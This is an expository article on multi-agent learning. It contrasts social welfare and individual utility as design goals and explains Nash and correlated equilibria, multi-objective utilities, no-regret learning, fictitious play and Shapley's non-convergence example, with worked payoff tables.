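# Social welfare versus individual utility as the goal of multi-agent learning

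## Rewards, utilities and two ways to judge an outcome

Multi-agent learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with several agents learning at the same time in the same environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a program that sets one traffic light, a robot in a warehouse or a person driving home. Researchers have applied multi-agent learning to urban traffic, air traffic control, the scheduling of electricity generators, and games such as Go and StarCraft. It differs from ordinary machine learning because each agent's results also depend on what all the other agents do, and those agents are learning too.

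The designer of a multi-agent system has to decide what counts as a good result. One option is to let each agent pursue its own utility, or that of the person it serves, and accept whatever outcome follows. The other is to decide first which outcomes are desirable, express that as a social welfare function (a rule that turns all the agents' utilities into one score), and design the system to score highly. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey of the field, Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) briefly argue for the second option on the grounds that self-interested learners keep reacting to one another, may never settle, and so are hard to predict or optimise for. Stating this argument precisely requires some terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trying actions and collecting rewards.

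### Games, strategies and equilibrium

The general model is the stochastic game. The environment is in some state, every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions (the joint action), together with some chance, determines the next state and a reward for each agent. An agent's policy is its rule for picking actions: for each state, a probability for each action. The joint policy is the policies of all agents taken together. The return is the reward an agent accumulates over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

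ρᵢ = rᵢ,₀ + γ rᵢ,₁ + γ² rᵢ,₂ + …

Here rᵢ,ₜ is agent i's reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The expected value of ρᵢ depends on the joint policy, but agent i chooses only its own part of that policy.

Most of the theory starts from the smallest case, with a single state and a single step. This is a normal-form game, and for two agents it fits in a table. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through it with these payoffs, the row agent's first:

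| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A pure strategy is one action played with certainty, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions. Each agent draws its action independently, so the probability of a cell is the product of the two agents' probabilities. Suppose the row agent cooperates half the time and the column agent a quarter of the time. Then the four cells have probabilities 0.125 (both cooperate), 0.375 (only row cooperates), 0.125 (only column cooperates) and 0.375 (both defect). The row agent's expected payoff is 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. The column agent, which defects more often, has an expected payoff of 2.625.

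A best response is a policy that gives an agent the most it can get when the other agents' policies are fixed. If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the row agent's best response in both cases, and the same is true for the column agent. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy in which every agent plays a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. Mutual cooperation is not one because either agent could gain 2 by switching to defection.

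The equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, while mutual cooperation has a total of 6 and leaves both agents better off. Game theorists call an outcome Pareto-dominated when another outcome is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. Mutual defection is the only dominated outcome here. Even (0, 5) is not dominated, because every other outcome gives the column agent less. Pareto dominance therefore rules out mutual defection but does not rank the remaining three outcomes. Preferring (3, 3) to (5, 0) requires a further judgement about how to weigh one agent against another. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a designer who asks only that the agents reach equilibrium has implicitly chosen the total of 2 over the total of 6.

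Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If both show heads, the agent who wants a mismatch switches to tails, the other follows, the first switches back to heads, and the other follows again, so the cycle repeats. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads with probability one half. John Nash proved around 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if agents may randomize over their actions.

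### When a reward has several parts

The payoffs so far are single numbers. In many applications the reward comes in several parts, such as money, time and pollution, and the return is then a vector with one entry per objective. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of two commuters, X and Y, travelling from the same place to the same destination. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 minutes, and if both take it they split the fare. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30 minutes. Written as (cost, time), with minus signs because less of each is better, the payoffs are:

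| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | X (−10, −10), Y (−10, −10) | X (−20, −10), Y (−5, −30) |
| **X takes the train** | X (−5, −30), Y (−20, −10) | X (−5, −30), Y (−5, −30) |

The table alone does not determine what X should do, because it does not show how X trades money against time. A utility function captures this trade-off by mapping an agent's return to a single number. The simplest kind is linear, a weighted sum of the objectives. Other kinds are less smooth. For example, a commuter who must arrive by a certain hour may get no value from a journey that gets there later, however cheap it is.

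The linear case shows how much depends on the utilities. Let X put weight w on cost and 1 − w on time. A shared taxi is then worth −10 to X, a taxi alone −10 − 10w, and the train −30 + 25w. With w below about 0.57, X prefers the taxi whatever Y does. With w above 0.8, X prefers the train whatever Y does. In between, X wants to do what Y does. At w = 0.7, a shared taxi is worth −10, the train −12.5 and a taxi alone −17. If both commuters have that weight, there are two pure equilibria, both in the taxi or both on the train, and both commuters prefer the taxi. If Y instead puts a weight of 0.9 on cost, Y always takes the train, and X's best response is to take it too. X then gets −12.5 instead of −10, although fares and journey times are the same and only Y's utility function has changed.

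### Shared or separate rewards, and whose utility counts

The commuters have separate rewards, but agents can also share one. In another of the survey's examples, a group of friends leave the choice of a holiday to software agents, one for each friend. The friends agree on what matters: low cost, a short distance from hotel to beach, many hours of sun, and many museums and other sights within 20 kilometres. Whatever the agents choose, every friend gets the same holiday and so the same vector of returns. The decision is hard because the friends value that outcome differently. One might give up a good deal of sun for the museums, while another might not visit any.

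Rădulescu and colleagues classify multi-agent problems by the rewards agents receive and by whose utility the system should serve. Agents receive either a team reward, which is the same vector for everyone, or individual rewards. There are three options for utility. Under team utility, all agents work for one common interest. Under individual utility, each agent pursues its own interest. Under social choice, the aim is a measure of welfare computed from the individual utilities.

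| | Team utility | Individual utility | Social choice over individual utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Employees of one company that wants profit and a clean environmental record | The friends' agents, each arguing for its own friend's taste | The same friends, from the viewpoint of an outsider who wants a fair choice |
| **Individual rewards** | Left out of the taxonomy | The two commuters | An auction whose organiser cares about the quality of the winning bid and fair payment of the bidders |

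The company example comes from the journal version of the survey, where Rădulescu and co-authors describe profit and environmental impact as company-wide figures that all employees can be assumed to pursue together. The survey deliberately leaves the cell for individual rewards with team utility empty. If two agents receive different returns, even identical utility functions yield different utilities, and the agents' interests may still clash, so the survey classifies such cases as individual utility. *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead treats individual rewards with a team utility as a separate setting and cites an existing learning method for it.

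The column determines what would count as solving the problem. With a team reward and a team utility, a single agent could in principle control everybody's actions and maximise one number. This is conceptually simple, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents (ten agents with two actions each already have 1,024). With individual utilities there is no single number to maximise, and the survey describes two alternatives. The agents can look for a stable joint policy, such as a Nash equilibrium, or they can negotiate a binding deal. A binding deal can reach outcomes that are better for everyone than any stable joint policy. For example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma would both cooperate if they could sign an enforceable contract.

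The row also matters, because agents that all receive the same vector can at least agree on which options to discard. None of the friends, for example, would choose a holiday that is more expensive, farther from the beach, cloudier and duller than another. With individual rewards, even this agreement can fail, since a joint policy may give one agent its best possible vector and another agent a vector that some alternative beats on every objective. Fewer options can then be discarded, which makes the problem considerably harder.

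Individual utility and social choice can describe the same situation. The friends, their tastes and the hotels are identical in both cells of the top row. The cells differ in whether the person judging the result asks how well each agent did by its own standards or how good the outcome was for the group. In the second case, the welfare function can include more than the agents' utilities. In the survey's traffic example, it may include pollution and how fairly waiting time at the lights is divided among vehicles.

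### Averaging first or averaging last

When policies or environments involve chance, a utility function leaves one more thing to settle, and it is easy to miss. There are two ways to combine a utility function u with an average over possible returns ρ:

- **Scalarised expected returns (SER)**: average the return vectors first, then apply the utility function, which gives u(E[ρ]).
- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR)**: apply the utility function to each possible return, then average, which gives E[u(ρ)].

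To scalarise a vector is to turn it into a single number. ESR and SER always agree when utility is linear, but otherwise they can differ a lot. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter who wants a balance of speed and comfort, so that utility is the product of the two scores. The commuter gets (0, 2) on day one and (2, 0) on day two. Each day has a utility of 0, so the ESR value, which is the average of the daily utilities, is 0. The average day is (1, 1), so the SER value, which is the utility of that average, is 1.

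SER fits when a policy runs many times and the user cares about the average, as with a monthly travel budget. ESR fits when each run matters by itself, as for someone who cannot be late on any given day. Players in the same game can also differ in which criterion they use. Ropke and colleagues describe a small gym with a treadmill and some weights, where an occasional visitor cares about each single workout (ESR) and an athlete cares about the balance of strength and cardiovascular fitness over a whole training schedule (SER). The occasional visitor always runs. The athlete then gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting, where the first number is cardio and the second is strength, and again values their product. Either activity alone is worth 4. Doing each half the time averages to (2.5, 2.5), which is worth 6.25, so the athlete strictly prefers to mix. An athlete who judged every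 session separately would have no reason to mix, because every mixture would be worth 4.

The choice between ESR and SER also affects whether an equilibrium exists. Under ESR, applying each agent's utility function to every cell of the table gives an ordinary game with one number per agent, so Nash's theorem holds. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, proved that under SER a game with non-linear utilities may have no Nash equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. For example, an agent whose utility function, unlike the athlete's, rewards extremes over averages loses by mixing and so sticks to pure strategies, but a game like matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Ropke and colleagues found that an equilibrium is guaranteed under SER if every utility function is continuous and no blend of two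 return vectors is worth less than the worse of the two. They also found that when a game has equilibria under both criteria, the two sets may not overlap.

In a later overview of the field, *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, Rădulescu (2024) concludes from the missing equilibria that strong disagreement between users can make a stable outcome unreachable without an additional mechanism, such as negotiation or contracts.

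### The argument from unpredictability

The case for the welfare perspective takes up only a few sentences of the 2019 survey. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Agents with different aims react to one another's behaviour.
2. This process of mutual reaction may not settle into a stable joint policy.
3. Where it does not settle, the utility that each agent ends up with is hard to predict.
4. What one cannot predict, one cannot optimise for.

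Therefore a designer should first decide which outcomes are desirable and then design the system so that the agents arrive at them.

The numbering is not in the original. Rădulescu and colleagues combine the third and fourth steps in one remark, that it is "hard to predict, let alone optimise for, utility", and they attribute this to the agents reacting to one another. They express the fourth premise through "let alone", which implies that prediction is the easier task and that optimisation is hopeless without it.

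They apply the remark to settings with individual rewards, although it appears in their discussion of team rewards. The premises require only that the agents want different things, which is true of the friends on holiday even though they share every component of the reward.

The first premise is about how one agent's choice changes another's. For example, a commuter with w = 0.7 takes the taxi as long as the other commuter does, and switches to the train as soon as the other changes. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is the best response to any choice, so an agent that knows its payoffs has no reason to react to what the other does. The second premise is that learning may not settle, which is weaker than claiming that it never does. Learning doesn't settle, for instance, when two players of matching pennies take turns switching.

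The third premise moves from the agents' behaviour to their utility, or how well off they will be. One could in principle know this without being able to predict each move they make. The survey does not say who is optimising in the fourth premise. It could be a single agent choosing its own policy or the designer choosing a learning rule for all of them, though the conclusion is addressed to the designer.

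That conclusion has two parts, deciding what is desirable and finding a way to get there. For the second part, Rădulescu and colleagues turn to mechanism design, the branch of game theory that sets up rules and payments so that self-interested agents bring about a chosen outcome. The payments are meant to make the joint policy converge. The incentives need not involve money. In the journal version, they discuss an online role-playing game in which a team goes on quests together and all members earn the same experience points, currency and gear but value them differently. A good outcome for the team may require some players to act against their own preferences. Human players who do this are often rewarded with a better reputation in their guild.

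The survey also notes that agents' utility functions may be private, which matters whether or not learning settles. Taking the taxi works out well for the commuter with w = 0.7 if the other commuter has the same weight, but badly if the other's weight is 0.9. Without knowing that weight, the commuter cannot work out a best response in advance, even with the full table of fares and journey times. The same problem affects learning methods in which an agent anticipates how its behaviour will change its opponent's next learning step. With several objectives, the direction of that step depends on the opponent's utility function. Rădulescu describes an approach in which the agent, unable to observe that function, fits a statistical model to estimate the step. Li and colleagues add that each agent's environment keeps shifting during training as the others learn, and that hidden utilities make the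 shifting worse. They consider optimisation with individual utility functions unsolved in general, and they think this setting matches most real situations.

Privacy is also a difficulty for the welfare approach, because a welfare function takes the agents' utilities as its input. Some people cannot put their preferences into numbers. Someone choosing a treatment for a serious illness would struggle to say exactly what side effects they would accept for a better chance of a cure. Others could state their preferences but would gain by misreporting them. Rădulescu and colleagues therefore want a payment scheme to lead to an outcome at or near the welfare optimum and to leave no agent with a reason to lie about its preferences.

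## Equilibrium and no regret as standards of success

A designer who lets every agent pursue its own utility still needs a way to judge the result. The natural test is whether any agent could have done better by acting differently. Nash equilibrium applies this test to a joint policy, but it is a demanding criterion. Under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium of every two-player game in a reasonable time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, concludes that people cannot either, because any procedure they follow is itself an algorithm. A less demanding test uses one agent's record of play.

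### Regret

Suppose agent i has played the same game T times. In round t it chose action aᵢᵗ and the others chose a₋ᵢᵗ. Its average regret is

Rᵢ(T) = max over a′ of (1/T) Σₜ [ uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢᵗ) − uᵢ(aᵢᵗ, a₋ᵢᵗ) ]

where a′ runs over the agent's own actions. This is the amount per round by which the best single action, chosen in hindsight, would have beaten what the agent actually did. A learning rule is no-regret if this average shrinks to zero or below as T grows, whatever the others do. An agent that always plays a best response also has no regret, so Hartline describes the condition as, in a sense, a "lower bound on rationality".

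No deterministic rule can meet this standard. An opponent who can predict the learner's next action can give that action a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner then gets nothing, while at least one of its actions would have had a payoff of 1 in at least half the rounds. Learners therefore have to randomise. A common method, exponential weights, gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have produced so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, a well-chosen learning rate keeps expected average regret below 2h√(ln k / T). For two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, this bound is about 0.017 after 10,000 rounds. The learner has to know what payoff each of its own actions would have produced, but it doesn't need to know anyone else's utility function.

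### What a group of no-regret learners reaches

Describing how a whole group plays requires a looser notion of equilibrium, in which the agents' actions may be correlated. A mediator could draw a joint action a from a known distribution σ and privately tell each agent its own part of a.

- σ is a **correlated equilibrium** if no agent gains by departing from its recommendation after hearing it. For every rule φ that replaces recommended actions with others, E[uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)].
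- σ is a **coarse correlated equilibrium** if no agent gains by ignoring the mediator and committing in advance to one fixed action. For every action a′, E[uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(a)].

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán illustrates the difference between Nash and correlated equilibria with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. The best Nash equilibrium has a total payoff of 9.33. A mediator can raise the expected total to 10.5 by telling both drivers to swerve half the time, and telling one to swerve and the other to go straight the rest of the time, choosing each driver equally often. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve,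 and gets 7 by obeying instead of 6. A driver told to swerve believes the other will swerve with probability 2/3, and expects 4.67 from either action. Neither driver gains by disobeying, so the scheme is a correlated equilibrium.

The coarse condition is much weaker. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the mediator picks one of the three throws at random and tells both players to make it. Every round is a tie. A player who committed in advance to rock would also break even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who is told to throw rock knows that the opponent will throw rock too, and could win with paper.

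The link to regret takes only a few lines. Let σ_T be the distribution obtained by picking one of the T past rounds at random and reading off what everybody did. An average over rounds is then an expectation under σ_T, so

Rᵢ(T) = max over a′ of E[ uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a) ], with a drawn from σ_T.

The right-hand side is the most that agent i could gain by committing to a fixed action if a mediator drew from σ_T. If no agent's average regret exceeds ε, no agent could gain more than ε by doing so, and σ_T is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε. No-regret learning drives ε to zero, so average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A stricter measure, swap regret, compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned under rules such as "paper every time I threw rock". If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, average play approaches the set of correlated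 equilibria. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) proves that when all agents use Optimistic Hedge, a variant of exponential weights, ε shrinks almost in proportion to 1/T, which is faster than the square-root bound suggests.

These results concern average play and don't describe any given round. In matching pennies, for example, play can cycle through heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–tails and tails–heads. Each agent wins two of every four rounds. Always showing heads would also have won two, so neither agent has any regret. Average play puts a quarter of the weight on each outcome, as in the Nash equilibrium, even though the loser of every round wants to switch.

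Xu and Zhao (2020) caution in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that average play approaches the set of equilibria but need not approach any particular equilibrium. They also caution that some games have coarse correlated equilibria made up entirely of strictly dominated actions, which are never a best response to anything the others might do.

### Opponents that react

Regret compares what an agent earned with what a fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the others. But if the others are also learning, they would have responded differently to that action. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma an agent's partner starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move. After 100 rounds of cooperation the agent has earned 300. Constant defection would have earned 500 against the partner's 100 cooperative moves, so the agent's regret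 is 2 per round. But this partner would have stopped cooperating after the first round, and constant defection would actually have earned 5 once and 1 thereafter, for a total of 104. A no-regret learner cannot keep cooperating even with this partner. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, point out that in the infinitely repeated game the standard requires constant defection.

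They give another game in which a learner does better by accepting a loss in each round:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down gives the row agent more than Up whatever the column agent does. But if the row agent always plays Down, an attentive column agent learns to play Left, and the row agent gets 2. If the row agent keeps playing Up, the column agent learns to play Right, and the row agent gets 3. The row agent has in effect taught the column agent, and Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning and teaching can't be separated when several agents adapt. A clever opponent can also exploit the way a learner adapts. Hartline reports that some learners with no ordinary regret let an opponent get more than it could by openly committing to a strategy, and that learners with no swap regret prevent this.

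In *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play*, Morrill, Sarfati and colleagues (2020) defend the hindsight standard by comparing it with the alternatives. A Nash equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing against opponents who don't play their equilibrium strategies, except in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Maximising the worst-case payoff means assuming that everyone else is colluding against the agent. The no-regret guarantee applies to the play that actually took place, however foolish or hostile the other players were. This is a fair defence when the agent cannot influence its opponents' behaviour, but it doesn't answer the example of the copying partner.

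### What multi-agent learning is for

Shoham and colleagues raised these points as part of a broader complaint. Much of the work they surveyed proved that if all agents use the same learning rule, play converges to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. They asked whether anyone should be disturbed when it doesn't. Their answer was that it depends on the purpose, and that researchers were mixing up at least five:

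| Agenda | Question | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Can learning compute the properties of a game? | Finding an equilibrium or other solution |
| Descriptive | How do people, animals or organisations learn around other learners? | Agreement with observed behaviour |
| Normative | Which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another? | No agent gains by changing its rule |
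| Prescriptive, cooperative | How should agents under common control learn? | The value of the joint policy and the cost of learning it |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | How should one agent learn in order to earn a high reward? | Its reward against a stated class of opponents |

Equilibrium matters much more to some of these than to others. Under common control there is "rarely a role for equilibrium analysis", because the agents have no freedom to deviate. For a single agent among strangers, equilibrium play can be poor advice. Shoham and colleagues cite, partly in jest, a 2005 rock-paper-scissors championship in Toronto with 495 entrants. The winner claimed to have won by reading opponents' minds. The equilibrium strategy, randomising evenly, would have given a player no edge over anybody.

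The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the article in 2007 along with several replies. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, replied that only some of the categories matter for economics. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that, for AI, multi-agent learning includes problems that game theory cannot usefully frame. Garrido-Merchán considers the original critique still unanswered. None of the five agendas quite fits the designer in the argument from unpredictability, who cares about the group's outcome but faces agents that are free to pursue their own interests.

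Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, objected to the way AI researchers borrowed from game theory. Game theorists studied learning to describe people. If people who follow simple rules of thumb end up at an equilibrium, economic models based on equilibrium are justified. For that purpose, it's reasonable to assume that everyone learns in the same way, and speed hardly matters. But designers of different artificial agents have no reason to pick the same learning rule, and each wants its agent to learn quickly. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the choice of a learning rule as a move in a game between designers, and require the rules themselves to be in equilibrium, whatever game the agents turn out to be playing.

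They show that such rules exist for two agents who can see each other's actions and payoffs. The agents first try every combination of actions once, so that both know the whole payoff table. Then they compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from then on. If one agent departs from this plan, the other switches to keeping the deviator's payoff as low as it can, so deviating soon stops being beneficial.

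The scheme can fail when payoffs are hidden. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's counterexample, the only equilibrium of the actual game gives the agents payoffs of 6 and 9. The second agent can behave as if its payoffs were those of another game that the first agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Play then moves to an outcome with actual payoffs of 1 and 10, so the second agent gains 1 by misrepresenting its utility and the first loses 5.

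### Arguments for the individual standard, and replies

One reason to judge results agent by agent is that the agents serve different people. Someone who sends a program to bid in an auction expects it to act for them, and has no reason to accept a loss because strangers gain more. But an agent can respond perfectly to the others and still serve its owner badly. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium that gives one of them 2 and the other 1, and missing each other gives both 0. In a third, mixed equilibrium, they miss each other five times out of nine and each gets 0.67 on average, less than either would get in the other two. As Garrido-Merchán notes, saying that an algorithm converged to a Nash equilibrium is therefore not a claim about performance.

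Another argument is that nobody may have the authority or information to plan for everyone. Xu and Zhao give the example of city traffic, where vehicles come and go, and drivers differ in what they want and how well they reason. A central planner would need to know everyone's utilities, whereas a no-regret learner can operate there without knowing that it has opponents.

Doing without a planner does not settle which equilibrium the agents reach. The two commuters with a weight of 0.7 on cost could both take the train and have no regret, although both prefer a shared taxi. Whoever chooses the learning rule can decide such cases, perhaps without knowing it. In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can play safe by hunting hare. Garrido-Merchán calculates that, under one standard learning rule with a little noise, they end up at the hare equilibrium, worth 3,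 instead of the stag equilibrium, worth 4, with probability 0.99995. More training does not change this.

The most practical argument for requiring equilibrium is that a prescribed outcome won't last if agents can profit by leaving it, as either player can by defecting from mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This limits what a designer can ask for, but it doesn't rank the stable outcomes, so a designer who demands only stability has to accept mutual defection. Which outcomes are stable also depends on the setting. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that if two agents can observe each other's payoffs and make side payments, there are learning rules in equilibrium with each other that bring the total payoff close to its maximum. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents don't need side payments, because the threat of punishment is enough to sustain cooperation.

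### Games with no equilibrium at all

All of these arguments assume that there is an equilibrium to aim for, and there may be none when agents apply their utility functions to average returns (SER). The smallest example from Rădulescu and colleagues has two agents, two actions and two objectives, and both agents receive the same vector:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | (4, 0) | (2, 2) |
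| **Right** | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |

The row agent's utility for a return of (x, y) is x² + y², which favours lopsided returns, and the column agent's is xy, which favours balanced ones. If the row agent plays Left with probability p and the column agent plays Left with probability q, the average return is (2s, 4 − 2s), where s = p + q.

The column agent's utility is 2s(4 − 2s), which is highest at s = 1, and the agent can always reach that point by setting q = 1 − p. The row agent's utility is 8 + 8(s − 1)², which is lowest at s = 1. Whatever q is, the row agent can move s at least one half away from 1 by playing Left or Right for certain, which gives it at least 2 more than it gets at s = 1. No pair of strategies can therefore be best responses to each other, because the column agent's best response always makes s equal to 1 and the row agent's never does.

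This can happen even when the agents share a utility function. Ropke and colleagues give a game in which both agents have the utility function x² + y², and every cell is worth 4 to one agent and 1 to the other, in the pattern of matching pennies. In an ordinary game both would mix evenly. Here, mixing evenly gives the row agent an average return of (0.75, 0.75), worth 1.125, while always playing its first action gives (1.5, 0), worth 2.25. Mixing guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary games because the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts, which is not true here.

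In *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* (2023), Ropke and colleagues explain the failure by treating each mixed strategy as a pure strategy in a game with infinitely many of them. They say such a continuous game always has an equilibrium if agents can also randomise over those strategies. But this second randomisation averages utilities, whereas an SER agent cares about the utility of its average returns. How often equilibria fail to exist depends on the users' preferences. An equilibrium is guaranteed under SER if users prefer a balance of goods to an extreme, as economists often assume people do.

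A mediator helps less here than in chicken. Rădulescu and colleagues consider a mediator who draws each of the four cells with equal probability. If agents judge their average return separately for each recommendation, neither gains by switching to the other action, since the row agent's utility is 10 either way and the column agent's is 3. But their definition of equilibrium considers only switches to a single action. If the column agent instead mixed evenly between its actions after a recommendation, its average return would be (2, 2), which gives it a utility of 4. If agents judge their average return across all recommendations together, the game has no correlated equilibrium either.

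## Why self-interested learners may never settle

Unlike the games just described, ordinary games always have an equilibrium. Whether players reach one depends on the game and on how they learn, though economists have often defended Nash equilibrium by arguing that experienced players eventually will.

### Fictitious play and the replicator dynamic

Researchers have studied two learning rules more than any others. George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a way of solving zero-sum games. Each agent assumes that the other will go on playing each action as often as it has so far, and picks a best response to that. For two agents i and j:

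x̂ⱼᵗ(b) = (number of rounds up to t in which j played b) / t

aᵢᵗ⁺¹ = an action a that maximises uᵢ(a, x̂ⱼᵗ)

An agent that learns this way has to know its own payoffs and see the other's moves, but it needs nothing else.

The replicator dynamic comes from evolutionary game theory, where it describes how the shares of competing types in a population change. Applied to learning, it describes how the probability xᵢ(s) that agent i gives to action s changes over continuous time:

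dxᵢ(s)/dt = xᵢ(s) · [ uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ) − Σᵣ xᵢ(r) uᵢ(r, x₋ᵢ) ]

The term in brackets is the payoff of action s minus the agent's current average payoff. Actions that do better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The replicator dynamic is the continuous-time version of exponential weights, the no-regret method described earlier, which computer scientists also call multiplicative weights. Let wᵢ(s) be the total payoff that action s would have produced so far. Exponential weights sets xᵢ(s) = exp(wᵢ(s)) / Σᵣ exp(wᵢ(r)). In continuous time, wᵢ(s) grows at the rate uᵢ(s, x₋ᵢ), and differentiating the logarithm of xᵢ(s) gives the bracket above. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) point out in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that fictitious play uses the same totals. It puts all the probability on the action with the highest total, whereas the replicator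 dynamic spreads it smoothly.

### Shapley's game

Game theorists once conjectured that the averages in fictitious play would always converge to an equilibrium. Shapley (1964), in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, refuted this with a game of three actions each:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

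Suppose play starts at Top and Centre, where the row agent gets 1. The column agent does better by switching to Right. The row agent then switches to Middle, the column agent to Left, the row agent to Bottom, the column agent to Centre and the row agent back to Top, which completes a cycle of six cells. In each cell, one agent gets 1 and the other gets 0, and the agent that gets 0 switches next.

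The only equilibrium is for both agents to play each action with probability one third. Every action then wins a third of the time, so neither agent has a reason to change. Fictitious play does not lead there. If an agent keeps its current action whenever two are tied, the first two laps go like this:

| Cell | Agent that gets 1 | Rounds in first lap | Rounds in second lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Centre | Row | 1 | 29 |
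| Top, Right | Column | 2 | 44 |
| Middle, Right | Row | 4 | 66 |
| Middle, Left | Column | 7 | 98 |
| Bottom, Left | Row | 12 | 145 |
| Bottom, Centre | Column | 19 | 214 |

The runs get longer because the number of times each new action has been played has to catch up with the number for the old one. When the column agent switches to Right in the second lap, it has played Centre 49 times and Right only 6 times. The row agent therefore keeps playing Top until the column agent has played Right another 44 times.

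Shapley calculated that each run ends up about 1.466 times as long as the one before, which makes each lap almost ten times as long as the last. The latest lap therefore always accounts for about nine tenths of all rounds so far, too many for earlier laps to balance out. Each action's share of past play keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%, whereas in matching pennies the shares settle.

Shapley's proof covers a family of games defined only by the order in which each agent ranks its payoffs, so the result does not depend on these exact numbers. The learning rule also matters little. Under the replicator dynamic, the agents' mixed strategies cycle through the same six cells, staying near each one for longer and longer. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a repeating sequence of cells is stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator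 dynamic.

Whether play settles can depend on where it starts, though. Shapley had both agents begin with a particular pure action. In *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, Ganzfried (2022) started them from random mixed strategies instead, and play reached the equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of this family.

### Games in which learning does settle

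Learning settles more reliably in potential games, where a single function P of the joint action tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent switches actions, its gain equals the change in P, so every profitable switch raises P. Since there are finitely many joint actions, P cannot rise forever. Agents that take turns making profitable switches must therefore eventually stop, and they stop at a pure equilibrium. Fictitious play also converges in these games, a result that Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, credit to Monderer and Shapley.

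Shapley's game has no potential function, meaning one that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever agent switches. The switching agent gains 1 at each of the cycle's six steps, so the function would have to rise by 6 over one full cycle and still return to its starting value.

The prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, is a potential game. Defecting gains an agent 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so its potential P can be 0 when both agents cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both do. P is highest at mutual defection, so learning reliably settles there.

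Two-player zero-sum games are special for a different reason, and there the guarantee is about average play. Let u be the row agent's payoff and −u the column agent's. Let v be the row agent's average payoff so far, and let x̄ and ȳ be the two agents' average strategies. If neither agent's average regret exceeds ε, then

max over a of u(a, ȳ) − ε ≤ v ≤ min over b of u(x̄, b) + ε

The left-hand inequality is the row agent's regret condition and the right-hand one is the column agent's. Together they imply that the best response to ȳ earns at most 2ε more than x̄ guarantees against any opponent. The same holds for the column agent, so x̄ and ȳ form an equilibrium to within 2ε. The argument works only because both conditions bound the same number v. In other games each agent has its own average payoff, and the two need not be related.

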